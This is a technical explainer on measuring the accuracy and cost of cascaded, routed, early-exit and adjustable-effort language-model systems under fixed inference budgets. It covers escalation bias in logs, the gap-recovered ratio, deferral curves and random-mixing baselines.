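# Measuring the capability of cascaded and early-exit AI models under fixed inference budgets

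## What are cascaded and early-exit models, and what is a fixed inference budget?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, receive queries that vary widely in difficulty, from greetings to proofs. An operator who runs the strongest model on every query pays top rates even for the easy ones. Many systems therefore have two paths. The default path, which is faster and uses less compute, answers a query unless something triggers escalation. The escalated path handles the rest, usually a minority. Some of these systems combine several models, and others are single networks that can stop computing early.

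A two-speed system is harder to evaluate than a single model run in one way, because its test score and the computation it uses both change with the setting of the rule that triggers escalation. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. An inference budget is the computation allowed for answering queries, and a fixed-budget score is the system's score under one such budget.

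### One query, four designs

A user might ask an assistant, "I take a tablet every eight hours, starting at 7 am. When is the third one due?" The answer is 11 pm, but a weak model may well count three gaps instead of two and answer 7 am the next day. For illustration, we assume that a small model uses 1 unit of the inference budget to answer the question and a large model uses 20.

In a cascade, the small model answers first. A checking component then gives the answer a deferral score, usually an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and compares it with a threshold. If the small model writes "11 pm" and the score clears the threshold, the user gets that answer and the query uses 1 unit of compute. If the score falls short, the large model starts again from the question and the query uses 21 units, because the total includes every model called, as *Compositional Conformal Risk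 Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes. Deciding after the small model has answered helps because the checker can inspect the answer, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result. If the small model writes "7 am" and the score is high anyway, the user gets a wrong answer.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built an early cascade out of commercial language models. One task was to tell from financial headlines which way the gold price was heading. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than those in the cascade, to score each answer by predicting whether it was correct. GPT-J, a small model, answered first, and the cascade accepted its answer if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise J1-L answered, and its score had to exceed only 0.37. GPT-4, the most expensive of the three, answered the remaining headlines. An optimiser chose the thresholds and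 the list of models together to maximise accuracy within a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost. The resulting cascade cost 80 per cent less than GPT-4 on these headlines and was 1.5 per cent more accurate.

Whether a cascade saves anything depends on how often the cheap answer passes. The cost formula in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) multiplies each model's cost cᵢ by the probability Pᵢ that a query gets as far as that model:

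E[C] = Σ cᵢPᵢ, with P₁ = 1 and Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the probability that model i's answer passes the check, given that the query reached model i. With two models, the sum is c₁ + (1 − a₁)c₂, where 1 − a₁ is the escalation rate, the share of queries that go on to the large model. This is less than c₂, the cost of going straight to the large model, only when a₁ is greater than c₁/c₂. If the small model costs 1 and the large model costs 20, the cascade saves money when more than 5 per cent of the small model's answers pass. If the small model costs 12, more than 60 per cent must pass. Neither threshold includes the cost of the checker.

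A router chooses a model before any model has answered, using the question and perhaps some record of what each model is good at. The tablet question is short and contains small numbers, so a router might well pick the small model. The total is then 1 plus whatever the router itself uses, which is often little because many routers are small text classifiers. If it picks the large model, the total is 20 plus the router's share, and a hard query uses none of the budget on a weak answer first. Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, give that as the main reason to route. The drawback is that nothing checks the result. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, point out that a router's choice is final. They also distinguish predicting how well a model will do on a question, which a router needs, from judging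 an answer that already exists, which a cascade needs.

Many real systems combine routing and cascading. Moslem and colleagues sort queries into clusters, send the hard clusters straight to the strong model, and check the answers that cheaper models give to the rest. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) reports that such combinations are common in production. ChatGPT is the best-known consumer product to have used a router. Papers also use the word "router" loosely. Chen and colleagues use it for the part of their cascade that calls the models in turn, although that part acts only after seeing answers.

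An early-exit model is a single network that can answer at several points in its computation. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally runs every layer, or block of arithmetic, for each token. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, attaches a small trained component halfway through a 28-layer model. The component uses the model's intermediate state to predict the next token and assign the prediction a probability. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the model outputs that token and skips the other 14 layers. Otherwise, it runs them. In the reply "The third tablet is due at 11 pm", the model might produce "tablet" at the halfway point but need all 28 layers for "11". The model makes this decision once per token, and the exit rate is the share of tokens that exit early.

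By the time it decides whether a token can exit, the model has already run half its layers and the exit test. The test converts an internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes about as much arithmetic as five layers in this model. A token that exits halfway therefore takes roughly 19 layers' worth of arithmetic, compared with 33 for a token from the unmodified model and 38 for a token that fails the test. A failed test wastes only its own arithmetic, because the upper layers continue from the state the lower layers produced, whereas the large model in a cascade has to start over.

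Other early-exit systems choose one exit layer for the whole answer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes the rule for classification, where the answer is one label from a fixed list. After each layer, the model compares the probability of the most likely label with a threshold, and it outputs that label the first time the probability exceeds the threshold.

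The fourth design is a single reasoning model with an adjustable setting, called reasoning effort, that influences how much intermediate working it writes before it replies. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max", though a given model may not offer all of them. The caller picks a level before sending the tablet question. The model then determines the length of the working, using fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. At "low" it might write a line, and at "max" it might check the answer several ways. The working does not appear in the reply, but OpenAI bills it as output, so the caller learns the cost only when the reply is complete. According to the guide, the working can take anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

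Anthropic's *Effort*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a test that doesn't specify the setting compares them at different levels. Moslem and Kelleher also describe methods that automate the choice inside one model. Some use the question alone to decide whether to turn on reasoning, much as a router would. Others produce a quick answer first and continue only if it looks poor, which is a cascade with one model.

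The idea is older than language models. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published an object detector for images that used quick early tests to rule out most of the picture and ran slower tests only on what remained. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, cite that work as a motivation and put several exits into one deep network. FrugalGPT then applied cascades to paid language models, whose answers are free text rather than labels from a known list.

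### What a budget counts

A budget can be measured in tokens, operations, money or time, and these units do not convert neatly into one another. Tokens are the easiest to count, but a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so token counts are better for comparing two runs of one model than for comparing two models. The number of operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications, depends on the model and not on the machine. Huang and colleagues count operations, and Kaplan counts layers' worth of arithmetic, which is a unit of the same kind.

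Customers notice the price of a call, which Chen and colleagues calculate from the length of the prompt, the length of the answer and sometimes a fixed fee. In March 2023 they found that ten million tokens of input cost 30 dollars with GPT-4 and 20 cents with GPT-J. Time depends on the hardware and on how many other requests it is serving. Moslem and colleagues measure both the time per generated token and the time from request to complete answer. A model that generates tokens quickly but writes long answers can have a low time per token and still take a long time to finish. In their experiments, the choice of time measure changed which models the system used.

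A budget must also specify whether it limits each query separately or the average over many queries. Under an average budget, hard queries can use what easy ones save. In the earlier cascade, the small model uses 1 unit per query and the large model uses 20. An average budget of 5 units lets one query in five escalate, since 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, and each escalated query uses 21 units, over four times the average. A per-query cap of 5 units never allows the large model to run, so the cascade scores exactly what its small model would score alone.

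Research on cascades mostly treats a fixed budget as a limit on average cost. Chen and colleagues maximise expected performance subject to an expected cost of at most b, and Dekoninck and colleagues do the same, measuring cost in money or waiting time. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) argues that cascades reduce average cost but are poorly suited to strict limits, because every escalation needs a full run of the large model.

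Commercial interfaces mostly offer caps. OpenAI lets a caller limit the number of tokens in a response, including those used for reasoning. Generation stops at the limit, and if the model is still reasoning, the caller pays for the tokens but may receive no visible answer. A test that grades only the final reply will mark that query wrong, even if the model was close to finishing. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic's *Task budgets* instead describes an advisory token allowance for a whole multi-step task, with a running countdown that the model can use to wrap up its work before the tokens run out.

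### Interruption and shared totals

Huang and colleagues turned these two scopes into formal problems, and their definitions fit language models as well as the image classifiers they studied.

In anytime prediction, a model must be able to give an answer whenever its computation is interrupted. Each input x has its own budget B, unknown in advance, and the pair is drawn from a joint distribution P(x, B). The aim is to minimise the expected loss E[L(f(x), B)], where L measures the error of the answer that model f can give within B. An early-exit network runs until it is interrupted and returns its most recent prediction. One example is a mobile app that must process video at a fixed frame rate on thousands of Android devices, where a slow phone gets through less of the network per frame than a fast one. A reasoning model under a token cap is not an anytime system in this sense, because it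 may have no answer to return when it reaches the cap.

In budgeted batch classification, a computation budget B, known in advance, covers a batch of M inputs. Easy inputs may use less than B/M and hard ones more, so the thresholds must be set to keep the total within B. Suppose a network has three exits that take 1, 2 and 3 units of computation to reach, and it must classify 700 images with 1,100 units. Huang and colleagues assume that an image reaching any exit leaves there with the same probability q, so the share leaving at exit k is proportional to (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹q, scaled so that the shares add up to one. Here q = ½ meets the budget exactly: 400 images leave at the first exit, 200 at the second and 100 at the last, using 400 + 400 + 300 units. The researchers then use a validation set, made up of images held back from training, to find thresholds that produce these shares. The budget is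 a soft constraint because the thresholds satisfy it only in expectation, and a batch harder than the validation images would exceed it.

### What users get and what the system can do

Delivered performance is how well a system does on the queries users send, using its own escalation rule. Reachable capability is how well it can do when nothing restricts escalation or computation. If the cascade accepts "7 am" for the tablet question, the user gets a wrong answer even though the large model would have answered correctly. This error lowers delivered performance but not reachable capability.

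A customer choosing between products needs to know delivered performance, because most of their queries will stay on the default path. Reachable capability matters to an evaluator asking whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because an attacker can pay for more computation, try again, or rephrase a request until the system escalates it.

The customer also has reason to ask about the rule itself, because operators usually set it with their own costs in mind. Cost-optimal routing may not be in the user's interest, and *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) studies when it is.

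McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that many evaluations still use a single restrictive budget, so a poor result may come from the set-up rather than the model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise criticises reducing an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) to one number, because this hides how much computation the agent could use before it had to stop.

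Running the strongest model on every query also doesn't show the most that the whole system can do. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right on about 6 per cent of the gold-price headlines, so a system that always picked the better answer would beat GPT-4 alone. For a single model, the highest effort setting comes closest to showing the ceiling. Anthropic advises users of Claude Fable 5.2 to start at "high" and to keep "max" for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and tokens do not matter. A benchmark run at "max" is therefore a better measure of what the model can reach than of what customers get at the default setting, though it must still finish within a hard limit on output tokens.

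## How large is the gap between default and escalated performance, and how should it be measured?

Operators of two-speed systems usually log each query, the path that answered it and, where someone has checked, whether the answer was right. Comparing the paths' accuracy in that log is the easiest way to measure the gap between them, but the result can have the wrong sign because the escalation rule sends harder queries to the stronger path.

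### Why accuracy in the log misleads

Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, 800 easy and 200 hard. The default path answers 95 per cent of the easy queries and 20 per cent of the hard ones correctly. The escalated path answers 97 per cent of the easy queries and 70 per cent of the hard ones correctly. The escalation rule sends on 150 of the hard queries and, by mistake, 50 of the easy ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the rule can roughly tell hard queries from easy ones but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within either group.

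The default path alone would get 760 + 40 = 800 queries right, or 80.0 per cent. If every query escalated, the system would get 776 + 140 = 916 right, or 91.6 per cent. The true gap is therefore 11.6 points.

In normal operation the default path keeps 750 easy queries and 50 hard ones, and on average gets 712.5 + 10 = 722.5 of these 800 right, or 90.3 per cent. The escalated path gets 48.5 + 105 = 153.5 of its 200 right, or 76.8 per cent. On the same 200 queries, the default path would have got only 47.5 + 30 = 77.5 right, or 38.8 per cent. Anyone who saw only the first two percentages would conclude that the slow, compute-heavy path was about 14 points worse, and might switch it off.

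| | 800 kept queries | 200 escalated queries | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default path | 90.3% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Escalated path | 95.3% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| Difference in points | 5.0 | 38.0 | 11.6 |

A fair comparison uses figures from the same column, but the log holds only the 90.3 and the 76.8, which come from different columns. If the operator replaced the strong model with a second copy of the default one, the log would show 90.3 per cent against 38.8 per cent, a difference of about 52 points between identical models. That difference would come entirely from how queries are selected for escalation. In the original system, the same selection effect hides the strong model's real gain of 38 points.

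The two logged figures are still enough to work out delivered performance. If e is the escalation rate, the system's accuracy is a weighted sum over the two groups:

A(system) = (1 − e) × A(default path on kept queries) + e × A(escalated path on escalated queries)

The system's overall score here is 0.8 × 90.3 + 0.2 × 76.8 = 87.6 per cent. The log doesn't record how either path would have done on the other's queries, so it cannot show what escalation adds or what the system would score if more queries escalated.

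The same problem affects companies that use their logs to choose between models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, point out that a default setting, a habit or an automatic selector decided which model got each logged request. A cheap model can therefore look competitive just because it received easier requests. Logging more traffic makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

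### Running both paths on the same queries

Evaluators can measure the gap by running both paths on every query, grading both sets of answers the same way and comparing them query by query. Escalation corrects an error when only the escalated path is right, and spoils a correct answer when only the default path is right. It doesn't affect accuracy when both paths are right or both are wrong, so *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) bases its analysis of cascades on the first two outcomes. In the worked example, escalation might correct 80 answers and spoil 4, a net gain of 76 that raises the system's accuracy from 80.0 to 87.6 per cent.

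*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses this design to test three pairs of models on educational assessment, each pair consisting of a small and a large model from the same family. Both models in each pair scored all 2,100 decisions independently, so the large model never saw the small one's output. The researchers could then simulate a cascade at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 by choosing which of the two scores to use for each decision, without rerunning either model. The simulation matches a real cascade only if the large model in that cascade also sees just the original question. If the large model receives the small model's draft, the test has to supply that draft too.

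In a cascade, the small model has already answered every escalated query, so the operator only has to save and grade that answer. Grading the rejected answer is better than asking the small model again. Some queries escalate because the model happened to answer poorly that time, and a second attempt would often be better, which would make the gain from escalation look too small. The operator still lacks the strong model's answers to the queries that weren't escalated. A router sends each query to only one model, so the small model's answers to the escalated queries are missing too.

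Running the strong model on all live traffic would defeat the purpose of having a default path, so Khosravi and Huo run the models under comparison on a random sample of requests. Random sampling removes the advantage a model gets from receiving easy requests, but it does not correct a biased grader. An automatic judge that favors long answers, for example, will still overrate the model that writes more. On the production log they studied, grader bias distorted the comparison more than the uneven assignment of requests did.

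Statistical adjustment of the log takes less compute, but it needs comparable queries that went to different models, and a strict threshold leaves few of those. Researchers who test such adjustments therefore start from paired data. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) used two datasets in which every model had answered every prompt. To imitate a biased log, the researchers kept one answer per prompt, favouring models that had done well on that prompt. They could then compare routers trained on the imitation log with one trained on all the answers.

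### Gap recovered

Once both paths have run on every query, one ratio describes how much of the possible gain the system delivers:

Gap recovered = (A(system) − A(default alone)) / (A(full escalation) − A(default alone))

In the example, this is (87.6 − 80.0) / (91.6 − 80.0) = 7.6 / 11.6, or 66 per cent. Full escalation would add 116 right answers. The rule adds 76 of them, and the other 40 are among the queries it does not escalate.

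*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) defines this measure for routers and calls it "performance gap recovered". The researchers trained routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers to send each query to either GPT-4 or the much cheaper Mixtral-8x7B. They also noted the measure's main weakness, which is that a router that sends every query to the strong model scores a perfect 1 but saves no money.

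A figure for gap recovered needs the escalation rate beside it, because a rule that picks queries at random recovers, on average, the same share of the gap as the share of queries it escalates. In the example, escalating 200 queries at random would recover 20 per cent of the gap and score 82.3 per cent. The rule recovered 66 per cent of the gap, so it chose queries better than chance. Ong and colleagues illustrate their method with the same comparison. One of their routers recovered half the gap by sending about 37 per cent of calls to GPT-4, whereas random routing would have needed to send 50 per cent.

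Two recent cascades show that recovering the whole gap between default and escalated performance can mean little. Both use a cheap model to judge other models' answers and pass doubtful cases to a stronger judge. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cheap judge was unsure so often that the cascade escalated 92 to 100 per cent of items, depending on the benchmark. On three benchmarks the cascade was effectively the strong judge alone, so it recovered the whole gap by definition.

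*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cascade that called GPT-6 only when a cheap judge was unsure. The researchers fixed the whole procedure before calling any model, then ran the cascade live on 400 pairs of answers from one benchmark and 170 from another. GPT-6 later judged the pairs that the cheap judge had kept, so that the cascade could be compared with GPT-6 alone on every pair. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, at 88.2 per cent on the first benchmark and 94.7 per cent on the second. It escalated 68 per cent of pairs on the first and 89 per cent on the second, and cost about three-quarters as much as GPT-6 alone. The researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which the cheap judge was weak, so these results are better evidence of whether the procedure is safe than of how much it normally saves.

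The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If full escalation scored 80.5 per cent and the default path 80.0, one extra right answer in 1,000 would move gap recovered by 20 percentage points. The ratio can also exceed 100 per cent, because a cascade sometimes keeps a right answer to a question that the strong model would have got wrong. This happened with the FrugalGPT cascade, which was more accurate than GPT-4 on the gold-price headlines. Reporting the three accuracies alongside the ratio shows readers when either problem has occurred.

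### How many escalated queries a test needs

Escalated queries are usually a minority, so even a large benchmark may measure accuracy on them imprecisely. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar queries. For an accuracy p measured on n queries, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, accuracy is 76.8 per cent on 200 escalated queries, so the standard error is 3.0 points and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 71 to 83 per cent. A benchmark of 100 questions with the same escalation rate would have only 20 escalated queries. The standard error would then be 9.4 points, and the interval would run from about 58 to 95 per cent, too wide to distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 escalated queries, which at this escalation rate requires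 about 9,000 queries in total.

Testing the default path and the full system on the same queries also makes the measured gain more precise. With a separate set of 1,000 queries for each, the gain of 7.6 points would have a standard error of 1.6 points. When both answer the same 1,000 queries, the 800 that are not escalated get identical answers and add nothing to the uncertainty. Escalation corrects 80 of the other answers and spoils 4, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points.

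Language models add a second source of chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To account for this, Moslem and colleagues run every configuration five times in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* and pair each run of the small model with each run of the strong one, giving 25 measurements of a system. They obtain an interval for the difference between two systems by resampling the questions and runs 20,000 times and measuring how much the difference varies. Each resample uses the same questions for both systems, so an unusually hard set affects both.

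### Gaps measured in 2026

Moslem and colleagues report all the figures needed to calculate gap recovered. TeleQnA consists of multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, and AIME is an American school mathematics competition. On both, a small model answered every question, and a trained classifier called the quality estimator decided which answers to escalate. On TeleMath, a set of telecommunications calculations, a router first sent 110 of the 201 questions to the strong model, and the estimator checked the small models' answers to the other 91. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies in the other columns.

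| | Test questions | No escalation | Random escalation | Estimator's choice | Full escalation | Gap in points | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 1,000 | 66.6% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 76.8% | 10.2 | 68% |
| AIME | 90 | 74.0% | 77.0% | 83.1% | 85.8% | 11.8 | 77% |
| TeleMath | 201 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 10.2 | 52% |

The random column gives the expected accuracy if the same number of answers were escalated at random. On TeleQnA, random escalation recovers 38 per cent of the gap, which implies that the estimator escalated about 38 per cent of the answers to recover 68 per cent of it. The estimator beat random escalation there by 3.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 4.4. On AIME the difference was 6.1 points, but the interval is wide, from 2.6 to 10.2, because there are only 90 questions. On TeleMath it was 1.7 points, and the interval just includes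 zero.

The three gaps are all 10 to 12 points, but the TeleMath average includes 110 questions that the strong model answered in both conditions. On the 91 questions where escalation could make a difference, the gap is about 22 points. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which queries are in the average.

The estimators' results may also be somewhat inflated because, during training, Moslem and colleagues kept the version of each estimator that did best on answers to the test questions. This could raise both the accuracy of the estimator's choices and the share of the gap recovered. The scores for no escalation and full escalation don't involve the estimator, so the gaps themselves are more reliable than the shares recovered.

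Bouchard compares each cascade with the best single model that the same budget allows. This is a tougher baseline than the default path, because an operator who can afford some escalation could instead run one mid-priced model on every query. He tested eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of computing the deferral score. Two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points on queries not used to choose the models or thresholds. The gains were below 4 points on two benchmarks and mostly between 5 and 8 points on the other three.

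The largest paired test of a commercial product comes from its vendor. LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests on to language models, compared its automatic router with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The router sends each prompt to Claude Haiku 4.5 (the cheapest of the three models), Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, depending on how complex the prompt appears. On the 8,399 prompts of RouterArena, a public benchmark for routers, the routed system got 68.6 per cent right and Opus 5 alone got 78.5 per cent, with the same grader for both. The router sent 79 per cent of the prompts to Haiku and only 4 per cent to Opus, and cut the bill by about three-quarters.

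With so many prompts, sampling error on the 9.9-point difference is well under one point. LiteLLM's summary of that difference is harder to interpret. The company says the router retains 87.3 per cent of frontier quality, meaning the router's accuracy divided by that of Opus 5. By that measure, the default path in the 1,000-query example also retains 87.3 per cent (80.0 / 91.6 = 0.873) without escalating anything. The share of the gap recovered would separate the router's contribution from Haiku's, but LiteLLM does not give a score for Haiku alone. The router recovered 46 per cent of the gap if Haiku would have scored 60 per cent, but only 6 per cent if Haiku would have scored 68 per cent.

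LiteLLM also ran a smaller test of 220 prompts through a live system, where the router passed 91.8 per cent and Opus 5 passed 94.5 per cent. The difference is six prompts, and the router sent only about seven prompts to Opus. On the test's 20 software-repair tasks, the router passed 15 and Opus 5 passed 17. Even if the two systems disagreed on just two tasks, both disagreements would favour the same system half the time by chance. Results from groups of 20 and 40 prompts can't establish which kinds of work the router does less well.

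No independent group appears to have repeated LiteLLM's test, but *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired comparison of six other routers in 14 settings. The researchers work at Fastino Labs and had no product among the six. They sent each router 800 queries, ranging from coding to office work, and recorded which model it picked. They then generated and graded the models' answers themselves, so that all routers faced the same questions and were graded the same way. The baseline for each router was a mixture that sends each query at random to either Gemini 3.7 Flash or Opus 5, in proportions that make its average cost equal to the router's.

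None of the 14 settings beat the random mixture. The best, a router that Wang and colleagues had fitted on their own training data, fell short by 1.0 ± 1.8 points, and the worst fell short by 10.5 ± 2.8 points. Poor model choice explains part of this, since some routers spread queries over models that are both weaker and more expensive than the best alternatives. But the routers still did not beat the random mixture when it was restricted to the models available to each router. A simple two-model router that Wang and colleagues built for comparison did no better than chance either.

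These results are less favourable than those of Moslem and colleagues, whose estimator clearly beat random choice on two of three benchmarks. The tests differ in two important ways. The estimator uses an answer to decide whether to escalate, while the commercial routers use only the question. Moslem and colleagues compare methods at an equal number of escalations, whereas Wang and colleagues compare them at equal cost. Matching cost also penalises a router that picks expensive models for long answers.

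## How is performance measured across a range of budgets?

A test at one escalation rate or one average cost measures a system's performance at only one of its many settings. To compare whole systems, researchers plot accuracy against average cost across all the settings. Many papers call this accuracy–cost curve a deferral curve.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve for a cascade, an evaluator first runs both models on every query and records whether each answer is right, the resources it used, and the deferral score of the small model's answer. For each threshold, the evaluator then works out which queries the cascade would have escalated and averages accuracy and resource use over all queries, which gives one point on the curve.

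Suppose a cascade receives ten queries. As before, the small model costs 1 unit per query and the large model costs 20. The small model gets five queries right and the large model gets eight. The evaluator ranks the queries from the lowest deferral score to the highest. Escalation corrects the answers to the first, second, fourth and eighth queries, makes the seventh wrong, and doesn't affect whether the other five are right. As the threshold rises, queries escalate in ranked order, and each one adds 2 units to the average cost.

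| Queries escalated | Average cost | Cascade accuracy | Random mixing at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 70% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 9 | 80% | 62.6% |
| 7 | 15 | 70% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 21 | 80% | 80.0% (at cost 20) |

The cascade matches the large model's accuracy of 80 per cent after four escalations, using less than half as many units. Further escalation doesn't help, and the seventh replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Escalating every query uses 21 units, one more than calling the large model directly. The curve shows how each threshold would have performed on these ten queries, but an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, so picking the best point afterwards overstates the system's performance.

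A router chooses a model before there is an answer to check, so its adjustable setting is usually a penalty on cost. The router in *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) predicts the quality of each model's output for a prompt, subtracts λ times the model's cost, and picks the model with the highest result. When λ is zero, the router ignores cost. Raising λ makes it favour lower-cost models, and each value of λ gives one point on the curve of quality against cost. The router's options included a single image model run for different numbers of refinement steps, so the same procedure works for a system that varies how long one model computes.

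### The random-mixing baseline

An operator with two models can reach any average cost between theirs without a router, by sending each query to one of them at random. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the probabilities for a budget B between the two models' costs, c₁ and c₂. The cheaper model gets a query with probability (c₂ − B)/(c₂ − c₁), and the more expensive one with probability (B − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁). In the example, with a budget of 5 units, the small model gets 79 per cent of queries and the large one gets 21 per cent, for an expected accuracy of 56.3 per cent.

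As the budget varies, the expected accuracy moves along the straight line between the two models. A system has to stay above this line to justify its complexity. The cascade in the table is well above it after two or four escalations and slightly below it after seven.

With more than two models, Jitkrittum and colleagues first discard any model if another is better on cost or accuracy and no worse on the other. They then mix the two remaining models whose costs lie on either side of the budget. They note that this is often a strong baseline. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that none of the routers they tested beat a random mixture of equal cost.

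A cascade has a harder time beating the line than beating random escalation, because random mixing never runs both models on the same query. The difference is slight when the small model uses 1 unit per query. But suppose the small model uses 12 units, the large model uses 20, and the budget averages 16 per query. A cascade can then escalate only 20 per cent of queries (12 + 0.2 × 20 = 16), while a random mixture can send 50 per cent to the large model. To match the mixture, the cascade must recover half the performance gap between the models by escalating a fifth of the queries.

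### Reducing a curve to a number

*RouterBench* (2024), an early benchmark for routers, summarises each curve by its average height. It first replaces the measured points with what it calls a non-decreasing convex hull: the lowest curve that passes on or above every point, never falls and never gets steeper. An operator can reach any point on the hull by switching at random between two settings. In the example, two escalations give 70 per cent at 5 units and four give 80 per cent at 9, so alternating between those thresholds gives 75 per cent at 7 units. The benchmark then averages the height of the hull, R(c), over a range of costs shared by all the systems:

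AIQ = 1/(c_max − c_min) × ∫ R(c) dc, from c_min to c_max

AIQ stands for "average improvement in quality", although the formula does not subtract a baseline. In the example, the cascade averages 74.7 per cent between 1 and 20 units, and the random-mixing line averages 65.0 per cent. Many later papers report the area under the curve, which is equivalent to AIQ when the cost range is the same.

Researchers can use RouterBench's stored answers to compute this figure for a new router without paying for model calls. RouterBench holds 405,467 answers from 11 models, with a quality score and a dollar cost for each answer, according to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026). The models are now old (GPT-4 and Claude 2 are among the strongest), and 57 of the 64 tasks come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

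Average quality over a range of costs depends on where the range ends. Suppose someone adds a system whose costs run up to 100 units. In such cases, *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) extends each shorter curve to the shared maximum cost, holding quality at that curve's best value. The cascade's average then rises to 79.0 per cent and the random line's to 77.1, so the cascade's lead shrinks from 9.7 points to 1.9 although neither system has changed.

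Peak quality is the highest accuracy anywhere on the curve. It can exceed the best single model's accuracy when different models suit different queries, as Li and colleagues found with nine image generators. Like gap recovered, peak quality does not account for cost.

Matched-quality cost is the lowest average cost at which a system matches the accuracy of the most accurate single model, divided by that model's cost. For the cascade in the example, it is 9/20, or 0.45. Papers abbreviate it as QNC, which *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025) expands as both "quality-neutral cost" and "Query-Normalized Cost". The metric is undefined for a system whose best result is even one correct answer below that of the most accurate single model.

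*R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures, and any one of them alone could mislead a reader. The router chooses both a model and a limit on the length of its answer. On subjects absent from the training data, its peak quality was 0.83, against 0.82 for an earlier router, CARROT. The areas were 0.71 and 0.67, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Matched-quality cost was 0.26 against 0.56, so R2-Router equalled the best model's quality for less than half as much money as CARROT.

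A strong model told to use at most 50 tokens may be cheaper and better than a weak model writing freely, but benchmarks usually store only one answer per model and query, so they can't show this. In the same study, storing answers at 16 length settings raised the area for an ideal chooser from 0.85 to 0.98. Some of that rise may be luck, because the ideal chooser takes the best of many more attempts.

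The area under the curve works as a ranking when one system's curve lies above the other's at every budget. But suppose that, as the budget rises from 2 to 20 units, system A improves linearly from 70 to 78 per cent and system B from 60 to 84 per cent. The lines cross at about 13 units. Averaged from 2 to 20 units, A leads by 74 to 72, but averaged from 8 to 20 units, B leads by 76.0 to 75.3. An operator who can spend 5 units should choose A and one who can spend 18 should choose B, but each average favours the same system for both operators. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add that comparing areas is meaningless when the two systems' cost ranges don't overlap.

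### What to count as cost

For a cascade, Zellinger and Thomson count the time and money spent on each model it calls. For a router, they also count the routing decision, although they consider its cost and delay usually negligible. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for ten routers. Eight took less than a tenth of a second. The other two took 0.26 and 0.55 seconds because they call an outside service to encode the query. A half-second delay may double the wait for a one-line reply, but it hardly matters when a model reasons for a minute before answering.

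Some routers call several models to split up a query and combine the results. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts the cost of every call these routers make. It leaves out the cost of the automatic judge that grades some of the answers, because the judge is part of the test rather than the system being tested.

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes, so Lu and colleagues multiply each count by its own price. On their main test, which uses short questions, a simple router called KNN cost $4.27 per 1,000 queries and GPT-5 cost $14.02. On 100 questions about long documents, KNN cost the equivalent of $300.30 per 1,000 and GPT-5 cost $45.70, and GPT-5 was slightly more accurate. A company that processes contracts would badly misjudge its costs if it relied on the results from the short questions.

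Caching further complicates the price of input. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they have kept the intermediate results. This discount can apply to the earlier turns of a conversation that stays with one model, but it is lost when a router switches models. A formula with one input price per model does not account for this difference.

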